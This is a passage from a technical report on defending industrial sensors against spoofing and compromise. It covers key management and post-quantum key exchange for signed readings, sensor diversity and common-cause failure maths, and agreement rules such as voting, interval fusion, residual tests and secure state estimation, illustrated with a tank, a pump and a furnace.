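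Replacing the tank's level transmitter can wait until it wears out. Adding a box beside the sensor makes sense earlier if the main worry is a compromised PLC.

### The life of a key

Suppose the plant buys a new level transmitter that signs its readings. Ideally, the transmitter generates its private key itself in the factory, and the manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that ties the matching public key to the serial number. Keys for MACs need a different arrangement, because the plant has to hold them too. In the substation scheme of Hussain and colleagues, each device registers with a key server over a secure offline channel and receives its own secret:

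S = H(identity ‖ master secret)

Each device's secret is computed from the server's master secret using a hash function, H. A thief who opens one device learns only that device's secret, but anyone who steals the master secret can compute every device's secret. Lotto and colleagues instead recommend storing one master key in every device, which simplifies installation. They acknowledge that this creates a single point of failure. Shared keys are therefore a poor choice for instruments that contractors can reach.

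During commissioning, an engineer has to record that the sensor with a given serial number measures the level in a particular tank, because a manufacturer's certificate can't establish that. The start-up check that Analog Devices describes likewise tests separately whether a sensor card is genuine and whether it has permission to work in the system.

Calibration creates a less obvious risk because a technician may apply test pressures to the transmitter in a workshop, where it will sign a simulated level of 5 m just as it would a real one. The controller therefore needs a maintenance setting that excludes the instrument's readings until someone has reinstalled and checked it. The plant should also restrict who can change the measuring range and log every change.

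If the transmitter fails at night, the technician on duty needs a replacement that works without help from the security department. The plant can register spare transmitters in advance without assigning them a role. The technician and the shift supervisor then jointly assign a spare to the tank, using a list stored on site, and an engineer reviews the change the next day. Without a procedure like this, the quickest repair is to switch authentication off, and staff may well leave it off afterwards.

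A failed transmitter still contains a valid key when it is sent for repair or thrown away. The plant has to revoke that key by setting every device that accepts it to reject it. If the transmitter shared the key only with the controller, the controller can delete its copy. If the transmitter was one of ten devices sharing a group key, the other nine need a new key.

### Renewing keys over several decades

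Group keys also need regular renewal, because a plant may not know that someone has stolen one. During the changeover, receivers should accept both the old and the new key, and the sender should switch only after every receiver has confirmed the new one. The substation standard provides message fields for this.

Key servers usually authenticate devices with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, both of which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. A transmitter bought today may still be in service when such a computer exists, although the computer could not falsify readings that a controller has already used. Quantum computers threaten MACs much less than the methods that distribute their keys.

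Hussain and colleagues therefore use ML-KEM, a key-establishment method that the US standards agency NIST has standardised to resist quantum attacks. The exchange has four steps:

1. The device uses the server's public key to create a random shared secret and a ciphertext, from which only the server can recover that secret.
2. It sends the ciphertext with a tag that depends on both the shared secret and the secret it received at registration.
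3. The server recovers the shared secret, checks the tag, and replies with a tag of its own.
4. Both sides derive a session key, which the server then uses to deliver the group key.

On a Raspberry Pi, each ML-KEM operation took between 44 and 113 microseconds. The device needs the exchange only when it sets up new keys, so computing time is no obstacle on similar hardware. Message size could be an obstacle, because the middle version of ML-KEM has a 1,088-byte ciphertext that would occupy a 9,600-bit-per-second serial line for 1.1 seconds. The tank's instruments would have to send it in pieces over several control cycles.

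ML-KEM replaces only the method for establishing shared keys. Certificates and firmware updates rely on digital signatures, which also need quantum-resistant replacements. Buyers should ask whether the manufacturer can change an instrument's algorithms through an update, and whether the instrument has enough memory for larger keys.

### How a key can stop a healthy plant

Suppose the tank's controller receives a new key but the transmitter misses the renewal. If the controller follows the substation rule, it discards every message whose tag doesn't match, so it loses its level reading even though the sensor and network still work. If it keeps using the last value, the tank can fill up to the float switch, just as it would in an attack that froze the reading.

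A wrong clock can cause the same problem. A controller that restarts with its date set to 2000 will treat all its certificates as not yet valid.

If devices contact the key server only to renew their keys, it can fail without any immediate effect. For example, if keys last 90 days and renewal begins after 60, staff have 30 days to repair the server before the first key expires. But if devices have to contact the server at every restart, a power cut that also disables the server could keep the whole plant from starting. ISA/IEC 62443, the main family of industrial security standards, requires that a failure in the certificate service not interrupt or significantly delay essential functions, according to *Towards ISA/IEC 62443-conform Public Key Infrastructures*.

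The controller also needs a rule for readings that fail the check. If it rejects them all, administrative errors can make it discard genuine readings. Accepting them all with an alarm lets an attacker get a false reading accepted just by removing the tag. Rejection gives a network attacker little extra power to disrupt the plant, since anyone who can corrupt messages can usually block them too.

CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a buyer's guide written with agencies from several countries, recommends certificates that "fail loudly" but let critical processes continue. The tank's controller could put that into practice by treating different failures differently:

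| What the controller finds | Possible innocent cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature, but the certificate has expired | Someone forgot to renew it | Accept for a fixed period, with an alarm |
| Tag matches the previous key | The transmitter missed a renewal | Accept until the changeover period ends, with an alarm |
| Tag matches no current key | A faulty renewal or a damaged message | Reject, with an alarm if it continues |
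| No tag from an instrument that normally sends one | An unregistered replacement | Reject until authorised staff approve an exception |
| Revoked certificate | A clerical error | Reject, with an alarm |
| Key server does not respond | A server or network failure | Continue with the current keys, with an alarm |

The plant should treat an expired certificate more leniently than a wrong tag, because a reading signed with the certificate's key still shows that the sender holds the private key. The grace period after expiry should be long enough to cover a holiday weekend but should not restart automatically. The plant also needs a safe way to run or stop the process without a reading it rejects.

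### Why operators leave authentication off

Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades, according to CISA's February 2026 guide, as quoted by MeriTalk. The agency interviewed operators in the water, transport, chemical, energy and food sectors and found that many wanted signed messages but had trouble justifying or maintaining them. Interviews can explain why operators leave authentication off, but they can't show what share of plants do so.

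Cost was a primary barrier to adding authentication. Operators often preferred to divide their networks into zones and monitor the traffic, because they found the cost of this approach easier to predict. Some also confused signing with encryption and feared that secure protocols would hide the traffic from their monitoring tools, although a signed message can remain readable.

Others worried that cryptography would delay urgent substation messages beyond their 3-millisecond limit. This is now mainly a concern for old devices with slow processors.

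Managing certificates is a harder problem. Most of the operators found it difficult and needed outside help. Often no single department is responsible, because operations staff maintain the field devices while the security team runs the certificate system. Operators feared that an expired certificate could block a critical safety message, and some considered leaving expiry checks off at first and enforcing them later. Help Net Security reports this fear but mentions no actual outage.

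CISA advises operators to sign messages widely and encrypt only where secrecy matters, such as for passwords and key exchanges. It suggests starting with remote access and firmware uploads. That order makes sense against outside intruders, but it leaves sensor readings until later. Some plants may never sign those readings with their present equipment. In Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026), Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure says that many sites cannot safely retrofit cryptography and will have to rely on monitoring and other layers of protection.

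## Choosing sensors that cannot all be fooled the same way

A plant can compare readings from different sensors whether or not it can sign them. The comparison only works if an attack that falsifies one sensor's readings leaves another's unaffected, so the differences between the sensors matter more than their number.

### Duplicates and different modalities

Many plants install three identical transmitters for an important measurement, which engineers call redundancy. If the diaphragm in one transmitter cracks, the other two outvote its reading. Diversity means measuring the same quantity in different ways, such as using both a pressure sensor and a radar gauge to measure the liquid level in a tank.

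*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes the main objection to relying on redundancy against attackers, which is that someone who can defeat one defence will have no trouble defeating an identical copy. Three transmitters of the same model have the same amplifier design and firmware flaws and are sensitive to the same frequencies, so an attacker who learns how to make one read low can do the same to the other two.

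Designers can make sensors less likely to fail together in several ways. Separation puts identical sensors on different cables and power supplies. Forced diversity uses different products in the hope that their weaknesses differ. Tailored diversity picks each sensor because it is strong where the other is weak. For example, a radar gauge can be paired with a level sensor that misreads when the liquid's density changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that separation can at best make failures independent, whereas tailored diversity could in principle leave no single cause that defeats both sensors.

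They also warn that independence is rarely a safe assumption. In software experiments, programs that separate teams had written for the same task tended to fail on the same inputs. Combinations of these programs were still much more reliable on average than single programs, but less reliable than they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

### What a shared cause does to a vote

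Suppose each of three level sensors has a 1% chance of being wrong at a given moment, and the controller uses the value on which at least two agree. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that two or more are wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.0298%, or about 0.03%

where p is 0.01. Voting has made the measurement more than 30 times as reliable as a single sensor.

Now suppose that 10% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that strikes all three together. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, β. The chance of a wrong result becomes approximately

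βp + 3((1 − β)p)² = 0.1% + 0.024% = 0.124%

The shared cause alone contributes over three times as much as all failures did before. Adding sensors would hardly help. With five sensors and a majority of three, the contribution from independent failures would almost vanish, but the 0.1% from the shared cause would remain. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, use a version of this formula that averages over the time between tests, which gives about 0.13%. They note that in this model a shared cause always disables every sensor, however the votes are counted.

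Field data suggest that 10% may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations with 1,746 process transmitters in total. They recommend a beta factor of 15% for transmitters, compared with 6% in an earlier handbook. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives between 1% and 10% for sensors.

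| Beta factor | Chance that the vote is wrong | Where the beta factor comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | Full independence |
| 1% | 0.04% | Lowest value in the IEC 61508 checklist |
| 6% | 0.09% | Earlier handbook |
| 10% | 0.12% | Highest value in the IEC 61508 checklist |
| 15% | 0.17% | Field data from six installations |
| 100% | 1% | Every failure strikes all three |

The shared causes in the maintenance records were mostly ordinary. Nine level transmitters gave wrong readings because their measuring principle did not suit the application. Three neighbouring pressure transmitters had clogged tubing, and another three had their measuring range set backwards. Rates varied greatly between installations and the number of events was small, so 15% is a rough average. SINTEF, where Hauge and colleagues did their study, has since updated the common-cause values in its *PDS Data Handbook*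 (2021).

### Why an attack is not a random failure

The chance that two sensors are both wrong is

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is)

For accidental failures with a beta factor of 10%, the last term is about 11%. An attacker who has found a signal that works on one transmitter can use it on an identical one, so the term approaches 100%, which returns the tank to the table's bottom row. The attacker can also choose when to attack, such as on a day when one of the three transmitters is away for calibration.

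The 1% figure is also meaningless for spoofing attacks. Engineers get such figures by counting failures over many years, and no comparable record exists for spoofing attacks on process sensors. A plant therefore can't justify using 0.12% as the risk from an attacker in a safety calculation.

Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless defend the use of probability in security. The attacker acts deliberately, but the plant's owner still doesn't know when or how an attack will come. Even without exact values, probabilities can show that one design is better than another over a wide range of assumptions. For the tank, a radar gauge lowers the last term in the equation more than another pressure transmitter would, whatever the chance of an attack.

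### Finding false independence

Two sensors may look independent on a drawing and still depend on the same wire. An engineer can check for this in four steps:

1. List every sensor that could confirm the measurement, including instruments that the plant installed for other purposes.
2. Trace each reading from the process to the controller and write down everything it depends on.
3. Compare the lists and mark each item that two sensors share.
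4. For each type of attacker, ask whether they could reach a shared item. If so, count the two sensors as one against that attacker, or separate them.

The table lists the items most likely to cause trouble. Several match what Rausand and Lundteigen call coupling factors, shared features that expose multiple devices to the same cause of failure.

| Shared item | How one cause can reach both sensors | Possible remedy |
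|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | A change in density shifts both pressure readings | A different modality |
| Location | Ice or dirt blocks the tube that feeds both | Separate connections to the tank |
| Cable route | Radio interference enters both cables | Separate routes, or optical fibre for one |
| Power supply | A disturbance enters both amplifiers | Electrically isolated supplies |
| Converter | A faulty or compromised input card alters both readings | Separate cards, or converters in the instruments |
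| Clock | A false time signal makes old readings look current | A second time source |
| Network | An intruder alters both messages | Separate networks, or authentication |
| Firmware | The same flaw lets malware into both | Different firmware, updated on different days |
| Supplier | A bad or tampered batch includes both | Different manufacturers, including for the main chips |
| Key | A thief can forge both sensors' readings | A separate key for each instrument |
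| Calibration | One technician repeats the same mistake on both | Different days and a second person's check |

Whether two sensors count as independent depends on the attacker. Suppose a tank's radar gauge and pressure sensor feed the same input card. Someone who aims sound at the pressure sensor's diaphragm affects only that sensor, but an intruder who controls the card can falsify both readings, so the two sensors count as one against that intruder.

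Buying from two suppliers helps less if both use the same radar chip or rebrand the same instrument. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, treat supply-chain risk and the attacker's effort as separate considerations when choosing how much diversity to use. Two brands may double the work of finding firmware flaws, but they also give an attacker two factories to target. Using both is reasonable if the controller acts only when the two instruments agree, but a bad choice if it acts on whichever reading arrives first.

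### Interference through the wiring

Power and earth connections need special attention because nearly every instrument in a cabinet shares them. Xiao and colleagues compare defences and rate redundant sensors ineffective against conducted interference, which travels along cables, because the signal can reach all of them. Some published attacks vary the supply voltage, which shifts the output of components inside the sensor. Others inject a signal into the earth line and exploit small electrical differences between the circuit's two sides. One attack of this general kind produced false touches on a touchscreen through its power cable, so the evidence again comes from outside process plants.

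Adding a second type of sensor probably makes spoofing through the wiring harder but doesn't rule it out. An attacker would need a ripple on the 24-volt supply that shifts the pressure and radar readings by the same number of centimetres, even though the two instruments have quite different circuits. Disabling both at once would be much easier. Isolated power supplies, good filtering and an optical link to one instrument reduce the risk of either attack.

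An attacker may also disable one type of sensor so that the controller relies on the other. *GhostTac* (2026), a study of attacks on robots' touch sensors, warns that blinding a robot's camera could force it to depend on false touch readings. In the tank, jamming the radar gauge would have the same effect if the controller then accepted the pressure reading without checking it.

### Three ways to measure the tank's level

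The tank can have three largely independent measurements. A differential-pressure transmitter compares the pressure at the bottom with the pressure above the water:

h = ΔP / (ρg)

where ρ is the liquid's density and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the density falls by 3% and nobody corrects for it, a true level of 3 m appears as 2.91 m. Hauge and colleagues found that density changes caused many of the drifting level readings in their records, and they consider different measuring principles particularly valuable for level.

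The radar gauge, mounted 5 m above the floor, times an echo from the surface:

h = 5 m − ct/2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between pulse and echo. At the target level, t is 13.3 nanoseconds. Besides foam, a ladder inside the tank can mislead the gauge by producing a false echo.

The third measurement is a flow balance, which adds up the water entering and leaving:

h(t) = h₀ + (total inflow − total outflow) / A

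The flow balance needs a starting level, h₀, and is not independent of any sensor that supplies it. If the software resets h₀ from the pressure sensor every hour, an attacker can lower the pressure reading a little at a time, and the flow balance will include the error after each reset. The software should reset h₀ only when the radar and pressure readings agree or when someone has checked the level manually.

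The flow balance is also accurate only for short periods. If each flow meter reads 50 litres a second with an error of up to 0.5%, the calculated level could drift by as much as 18 cm an hour. The calculation can therefore expose a sudden false jump in level, but not a slow change over a day.

To hide an extra metre of water from the pressure sensor, the radar gauge and the flow meter, an attacker must lower the measured pressure by 9.8 kilopascals, delay the radar echo by 6.7 nanoseconds and falsify the flow record. Doing this physically takes three kinds of equipment and close coordination. An intruder with access to the controller's memory only needs to change a few numbers, unless a separate device compares the readings.

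### A pump and a furnace

Rotating machines offer several indirect measurements. For example, the controller of the tank's outlet pump stops the pump if it vibrates too much. If the pump runs dry and an attacker keeps the vibration reading normal, the motor current will still fall, because the motor is no longer moving water. A microphone may also pick up the change in noise.

A vibration sensor, a microphone and a motor-current sensor can all confirm the pump's speed. At 1,470 revolutions a minute, the vibration signal has a peak at 24.5 hertz, and the microphone usually records the same tone. Slight unevenness in the rotor also adds weak components at 25.5 and 74.5 hertz to a 50-hertz motor current. Some faults are harder to cross-check. A worn bearing, for instance, can shake the pump without noticeably changing the current.

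Sound and vibration are a poor choice if they are the only two measurements being compared. The small silicon accelerometers in many cheap vibration sensors respond to sound at certain frequencies, and microphones respond to ultrasound. Xiao and colleagues list acoustic attacks on motion sensors from as far as 7.7 m away. An attacker might need a different frequency for each sensor, but could use similar equipment for both. Motor current is a better measurement to pair with vibration, and sound can serve as a cheap third check.

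IEEE Spectrum's *New Security Technology Detects Malicious Cyberattacks on Drones, Cars, and Robots* describes a drone demonstration by Mitsubishi Electric. The company first attacked only the drone's accelerometer with ultrasound. Detection software found a lasting disagreement with the gyroscope, which measures rotation, and the drone landed safely. The company then switched the software off and attacked both sensors with separate ultrasound signals, and the drone fell to the ground. Because the software was off in the second trial, the demonstration doesn't show whether it would have caught the combined attack.

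Furnace controllers typically rely on thermocouples. Adding more of them may not help against radio interference, since Tu and colleagues saw the readings of two thermocouples shift together. A thermal camera looking through a window instead measures infrared radiation from the walls. If an attacker makes the thermocouples read 100°C too low, the controller burns more fuel, and the camera shows the walls getting hotter.

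The camera has its own errors. The total radiation from a surface is proportional to εT⁴, where T is the absolute temperature and ε is the emissivity, a measure of how well the surface radiates. If ε is 10% lower than the camera's setting, a camera that measures total radiation reads a wall at 927°C as about 31°C too cool. The plant has to tolerate differences of that size between sensors, so an attacker could falsify a reading by a similar amount without being detected. Smoke can also block the camera's view, and Xiao and colleagues report that cheap lasers have dazzled optical sensors from more than 10 m away.

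Motor current and sound add weaker evidence. The combustion air fan's current shows roughly how hard the furnace is working, and unusually high air and fuel use is suspicious when the reported temperature is low. A microphone can help confirm that the burner is lit, but it can't show how hot the furnace is.

### What extra data sources added in experiments

The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built a platform called Cymbiote to monitor field devices, which usually lack the security software found on office computers. *Fused Sensor Analysis and Advanced Control of Industrial Field Devices for Security* (Rice, Seppala and colleagues, 2019) describes how Cymbiote combines several streams of digital and physical data from these devices. The researchers tried different kinds of attack and made an initial analysis of machine-learning detection. In a three-year project with an approved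 budget of $660,000, Idaho National Laboratory (INL) developed a comparable system that combines a device's electromagnetic and heat emissions with its network traffic. Both systems look for signs that a device is misbehaving rather than measuring the process a second time.

In *ProvICS*, Shibbir and Tosh (2026) tested how well combined data can reveal attacks. They connected a real controller to a simulated chemical reactor and ran 32 attacks, some of which included false sensor readings. They recorded activity on the supervisory computer and the controller, network messages, and process values. Removing any one of these sources would make at least one stage of the attacks hard or impossible to see. A detector that combined sources caught all 32 attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.40%.

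A re-test three months later makes this result look less impressive. The normal and attack data came from separate recordings, so a detector could do well by learning to tell the recordings apart. Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, found that they could do this almost perfectly with the three computer and network sources, using data from before the first attack began. When they compared attack periods with quiet periods from the same recording, the process values became the most useful single source. Adding them to the other three sources helped rank attack periods above quiet ones at every time resolution tested.

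But the combined detector was also in alarm for 93–95% of the time outside the labelled attacks. One alarm lasted 3.8 hours and spanned several attacks. Some of the alarm time outside the attacks may reflect their after-effects, and Ozbek and colleagues deliberately used a simple detector, so the 93–95% figure doesn't directly contradict the 1.40%. Still, it shows that a plant shouldn't buy an extra data source based on detection rate alone.

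These tests support monitoring the process as well as the network. However, all the process values passed through one controller, so the tests do not measure how much a radar gauge adds to a pressure sensor. The argument for using both rests mainly on physics and on demonstrations with other machines.

### The price of a second modality

In comparing defences, Xiao and colleagues give redundant sensors their highest rating for cost, maintenance and inconvenience. The radar gauge needs an opening in the tank's roof, a cable on a separate route, an isolated power supply and a channel on a different input card. Installing all this can cost more than the gauge itself, especially if the tank has to be emptied first.

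A second type of sensor adds maintenance costs for decades, because the plant needs another type of spare, another calibration procedure and technicians who understand both instruments. Hauge and colleagues warn that staff who rarely work on a type of device become less familiar with it and may make more mistakes. Rausand and Lundteigen add that some industries avoid diversity for this reason, even though the IEC 61508 checklist rewards it. A badly maintained radar gauge will also disagree with a working pressure sensor and cause false alarms.

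The cheapest extra measurement is often one the plant already has. The tank's flow meters may already be installed for billing, and many electronic motor drives report current without an added sensor. The plant pays mainly for software and for checking what these readings have in common with the original sensor.

### When there is no second modality

Some quantities are hard to measure in two different ways. Most industrial pressure sensors, for example, rely on a bending diaphragm, and Hauge and colleagues expect diverse sensors to help less with pressure than with level. Two pressure sensors can still differ in design, manufacturer, tapping point and power supply. Xiao and colleagues suggest building several transducers with different resonant frequencies into one accelerometer, so that a single tone cannot disturb them all. This might also work for other sensors with vibrating or flexible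 parts.

A known physical relationship sometimes lets a plant check a sensor against a different kind of sensor instead of a duplicate. In a boiler where steam and water are in balance, the temperature determines the pressure. Water boils at about 180°C at 10 bar and 184°C at 11 bar, so a thermometer can expose a pressure reading that is wrong by a bar or more. The relationship no longer holds once the steam leaves the water and is heated further.

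For composition and acidity, the only independent check may be an occasional laboratory sample, which would reveal a lasting error after hours but would miss a sudden attack. The plant can limit how far and how fast the controller may move a valve in response to these measurements. Where the danger is excess pressure, it should also keep a mechanical relief valve, which opens under the pressure itself and needs no sensor.

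## Setting the rule by which sensors must agree

Even working sensors give slightly different readings, so the controller needs an agreement rule, a test that decides whether the differences are small enough to ignore. The simplest rules compare sensors that measure the same quantity. More demanding rules use a model of the plant to compare different quantities, such as a level and a flow. All of these rules accept a false reading if it stays within the normal differences between sensors or if enough other falsified sensors agree with it. They differ mainly in how large an error an attacker can cause this way.

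### Voting

With three level sensors, the controller can use the median, the middle reading. If the sensors read 3.00, 3.02 and 2.00 m, the median is 3.00 m, whereas the average is 2.67 m. As long as an attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors, the median stays within the range of the genuine readings. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) notes that this protection disappears once more than half are false. It also cites a finding that neither the median nor similar methods can guarantee an accurate result when the number of false sensors is unknown.

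A safety instrumented system usually votes on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the level in a tank is above the limit. Under two-out-of-three voting, the system shuts the process down when at least two of three sensors indicate that the level is above the limit. In general, if M of N sensors must vote for a shutdown, an attacker must falsify N − M + 1 of them to prevent a necessary shutdown and M of them to cause an unnecessary one.

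| Votes needed for a shutdown | False sensors needed to prevent one | False sensors needed to cause one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |

Only the last arrangement withstands one falsified sensor in both directions. These numbers apply only if the attacker has to falsify each sensor separately, which is unlikely if all three are the same model.

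The plant should also investigate every sensor that is repeatedly outvoted. Otherwise, an attacker could falsify one sensor now, with no visible effect, and a second next month, giving the false readings a majority.

### Marzullo's interval fusion

A simple vote ignores the fact that some sensors are more accurate than others. A method by the computer scientist Keith Marzullo takes this into account by turning each reading into an interval:

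[y − ε, y + ε]

where y is the reading and ε is the largest error that the sensor should ever have. If the sensor works, the true value lies somewhere in its interval. Suppose that at most f of n sensors are wrong. At least n − f intervals then contain the true value, so the software finds all the points that lie in at least n − f intervals. The fused interval runs from the lowest of these points to the highest. *Time/Computationally Optimal Network Architecture* (2013) lists several related methods, including one that usually gives a narrower result.

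For example, suppose three thermometers, each accurate to within 2°C, read 100, 101 and 104°C, and an attacker has falsified the third. Their intervals are [98, 102], [99, 103] and [102, 106]. With f = 1, the software looks for temperatures that lie in at least two intervals. The first two overlap from 99 to 102 and the last two from 102 to 103, so the fused interval is [99, 103]. A controller that raises an alarm only when two intervals fail to overlap will not raise one here, because the false interval touches [98, 102] at 102.

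The midpoint of the fused interval is 101°C, only slightly above the 100.5°C given by the two genuine sensors alone. But the true temperature lies between 99 and 102°C, so the third sensor is wrong by 2 to 5°C, and a controller that went back to using that sensor after the check would take on the whole error. Setting f to 0 would also be a mistake, because the three intervals share only one point, 102°C. The fused result would look exact but could be wrong by up to 3°C. If the thermometers were accurate to within 1°C, the same three readings would trigger an alarm.

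The fused interval contains the true value as long as no more than f sensors are wrong. Its maximum width depends on how large f is compared with n:

- If f is less than a third of n, the fused interval is never wider than the widest genuine interval.
- If f is at least a third but less than half of n, it is never wider than the widest of all the intervals, including the false ones.
- If f is half of n or more, it can be arbitrarily wide.

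The first limit follows from counting. At least n − f intervals contain the lowest point of the fused interval. At most f of these are false, so at least n − 2f are genuine. The same is true of the highest point. If n is greater than 3f, the sizes of these two genuine groups add up to more than n − f, the total number of genuine sensors, so at least one genuine interval belongs to both groups. That interval contains both ends of the fused interval, so the fused interval can't be wider than it. In a ten-sensor simulation in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022), Marzullo's method performed well with up to three faulty sensors, which is consistent with this limit.

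The choice of the tolerance ε often matters more than the choice of method. In *Adaptive Transient Fault Model for Sensor Attack Detection*, Jo, Park and colleagues used data from a small ground robot that measures its speed with two wheel sensors and GPS. Their software raises an alarm when two sensors' intervals fail to overlap more often than occasional glitches would explain. They added 0.22 m/s to the GPS readings while the robot was driving at 0.4 m/s. With tolerances suited to higher speeds (0.10 m/s for the wheel sensors and 0.14 m/s for GPS), the software missed the attack because these add up to 0.24 m/s, more than the 0.22 m/s added to the readings. With tolerances measured while driving at 0.4 m/s (0.04 m/s and 0.11 m/s), it detected the attack quickly. Neither setting caused a false alarm in normal driving.

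A plant could store a separate tolerance for each operating mode. For example, a tank's radar gauge needs a wide tolerance while water is splashing in and a much narrower one when the surface is calm.

### Residual tests against a plant model

Voting and interval fusion need several sensors for the same quantity. A residual test compares a reading with a prediction instead. For the tank, the mass balance supplies the prediction:

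r(k) = y(k) − [ĥ(k−1) + T · (Q_in − Q_out) / A]

Here r(k) is the residual in cycle k, y(k) is the new level reading, ĥ(k−1) is the previous estimate of the level, and T is the length of the control cycle. A common version, the chi-squared test, rejects the reading if

r² / S > 3.841

where S is the variance that the residual normally has. A working sensor exceeds this threshold in about 5% of readings, so a plant would normally wait for several in a row or choose a higher threshold. If the residual has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the test accepts differences of up to 1.96 cm. It would easily catch a sudden jump of a metre.

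A slow change is harder to catch, because the software uses each accepted reading to correct its estimate and bases the next prediction on the corrected estimate. Suppose it corrects the estimate by a tenth of each residual, once a second. A false reading that stays 1.9 cm below the prediction passes every test, yet it lowers the estimate by 1.9 mm a second. The estimate would be a metre too low after just under nine minutes.

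The remedy is a prediction that the suspect sensor cannot influence. A flow balance that starts from a trusted level and then ignores the level sensor would expose this attack in less than half a minute. With the flow meters described earlier, the balance's error can grow by up to 18 cm an hour, so an attacker who stays below that rate could still evade this check. At that rate, adding a metre of water would take about five and a half hours, which gives operators and other sensors much more time to detect the attack.

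Xiao and colleagues describe two generations of such models. The earlier one used linear equations to predict how a system should respond to its controls, and the later one used nonlinear equations, which improved detection. A distillation column that must run under widely varying conditions generally needs a nonlinear model.

Some residual tests compare two sensors that measure related quantities. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues, 2019) compares a phone's gyroscope with its magnetometer, which measures the phone's direction relative to the Earth's magnetic field. The change in direction has to match the gyroscope's turning speed, just as the change in a tank's level has to match the net inflow. Software that examined only one sensor could detect garbled readings but not a recording of earlier genuine ones. The comparison could detect both, as long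 as the attacker didn't control both sensors, but it has to tolerate at least twice as much measurement noise.

*Gyro-Mag* (Lee, 2025) used the same relationship to estimate the gyroscope's readings from the magnetometer. The method had a false-positive rate of 0.052% and could keep a device running on the estimates during an attack. The evidence comes from phones, motion sensors and recordings of people moving, so it supports the principle but gives little indication of how accurate a plant's model would be.

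### Secure state estimation

Detecting a disagreement doesn't always reveal which sensor is wrong. Secure state estimation tries to recover the plant's true state, meaning all the quantities that determine what it will do next, even though some sensors are false. A simple mathematical model is

x(k+1) = A·x(k)

y_i(k) = C_i·x(k) + a_i(k)

where x is the state, A describes how it changes from one cycle to the next, and C_i describes what sensor i measures. The last term, a_i, is the attacker's addition, which is zero for a genuine sensor. Noise and control commands are left out to keep the argument short.

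Engineers call a system observable if its sensors' readings over several cycles determine the state uniquely. It is sparse observable for a given number of sensors if it remains observable after the removal of any group of that size. To correct s falsified sensors, the system has to stay observable after the removal of any 2s. The reason is as follows:

1. Suppose two different states, x and x′, could each explain all the readings if no more than s sensors were false.
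2. The first explanation blames up to s sensors, and the second blames up to s others.
3. Setting all of these aside removes at most 2s sensors. The remaining ones are genuine under both explanations, so their readings fit both x and x′.
4. If the remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, x and x′ must be the same, so there is only one explanation.

If the system fails this condition, an attacker can create readings with two equally good explanations. Suppose the tank has only three sensors: a pressure sensor that reads a steady 2 m, a radar gauge that reads a steady 3 m, and a net flow meter that reads zero. Either the level is 3 m and the pressure reading is false, or it is 2 m and the radar reading is false. The flow reading fits both explanations because the meter measures only changes. Removing the two level sensors leaves nothing that can determine the level, so the tank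 fails the test for s = 1. A third level sensor would solve the problem. So would a trusted level from before the attack, because the software could use it to calculate the present level.

Detecting an attack is easier than correcting for it. The software only has to rule out that the readings came from a different state with no attack, so the system must stay observable when any s sensors are removed. The tank meets this condition, so its controller can detect that something is wrong even though it can't identify which sensor is correct.

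If every sensor measures the same quantity, the condition reduces to needing at least 2s + 1 sensors. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) uses this fact in an algorithm for N sensors, up to q of them false. The algorithm averages the readings in every group of N − q sensors and finds the largest difference between that average and any reading in the group. It can then use the group for which this difference is smallest. Every group contains at least N − 2q genuine sensors, so a false reading has to stay close to a genuine one to be included. *Secure Estimation and Attack Isolation for Connected and Automated Driving* (2021) applies a similar argument to cars that share measurements, where the false sources may change from one moment to the next.

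For a single quantity, the median is simpler and leaves less room for error. Methods that search groups of sensors are more useful when each sensor reveals only part of the state, but the number of groups grows quickly, from ten when choosing two suspects from five sensors to about 47 trillion when choosing 20 from 50. Fang and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid this search.

### How large an undetected error can be

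Two intervals overlap as long as their readings differ by no more than the sum of their tolerances:

|y₁ − y₂| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

If the genuine sensor is off by its full tolerance, ε₁, in the same direction as a false reading, the false reading can differ from the true value by up to 2ε₁ + ε₂ and still pass the agreement check, where ε₂ is the spoofed sensor's tolerance. For two level sensors accurate to within 3 cm, this is 9 cm.

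The error in the value the controller uses also depends on how it combines the readings. The table gives the worst-case error for the tank if all the sensors are accurate to within 3 cm.

| Rule | One false sensor | Two false sensors |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, no comparison | Full 5 m range | – |
| Two intervals must overlap, controller uses the average | 6 cm | Full 5 m range |
| Median of three | 3 cm | Full 5 m range |
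| Marzullo's method with three sensors and f = 1, controller uses the midpoint | 3 cm | Full 5 m range |
| Best-agreeing pair of three, controller uses the average | 6 cm | Full 5 m range |
| All three intervals must overlap, controller uses the median | 3 cm | 9 cm |

With the median or Marzullo's method, one false sensor can't cause a larger error than a genuine sensor might cause by itself. Requiring all three sensors to agree also limits the damage from two false ones, because their readings must still agree with the third. But any single sensor can then make the controller reject the measurement, so an attacker can stop the plant more easily.

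An error of a few centimetres is harmless in a storage tank. In the furnace described earlier, the thermal camera can be off by 31°C and the thermocouple by 5°C, so a spoofed thermocouple could read 36°C too low and its error range would still overlap with that of a camera showing the true temperature. That might ruin a batch without setting off an alarm. Engineers should therefore calculate the largest error the rule could miss and check whether the process can tolerate it.

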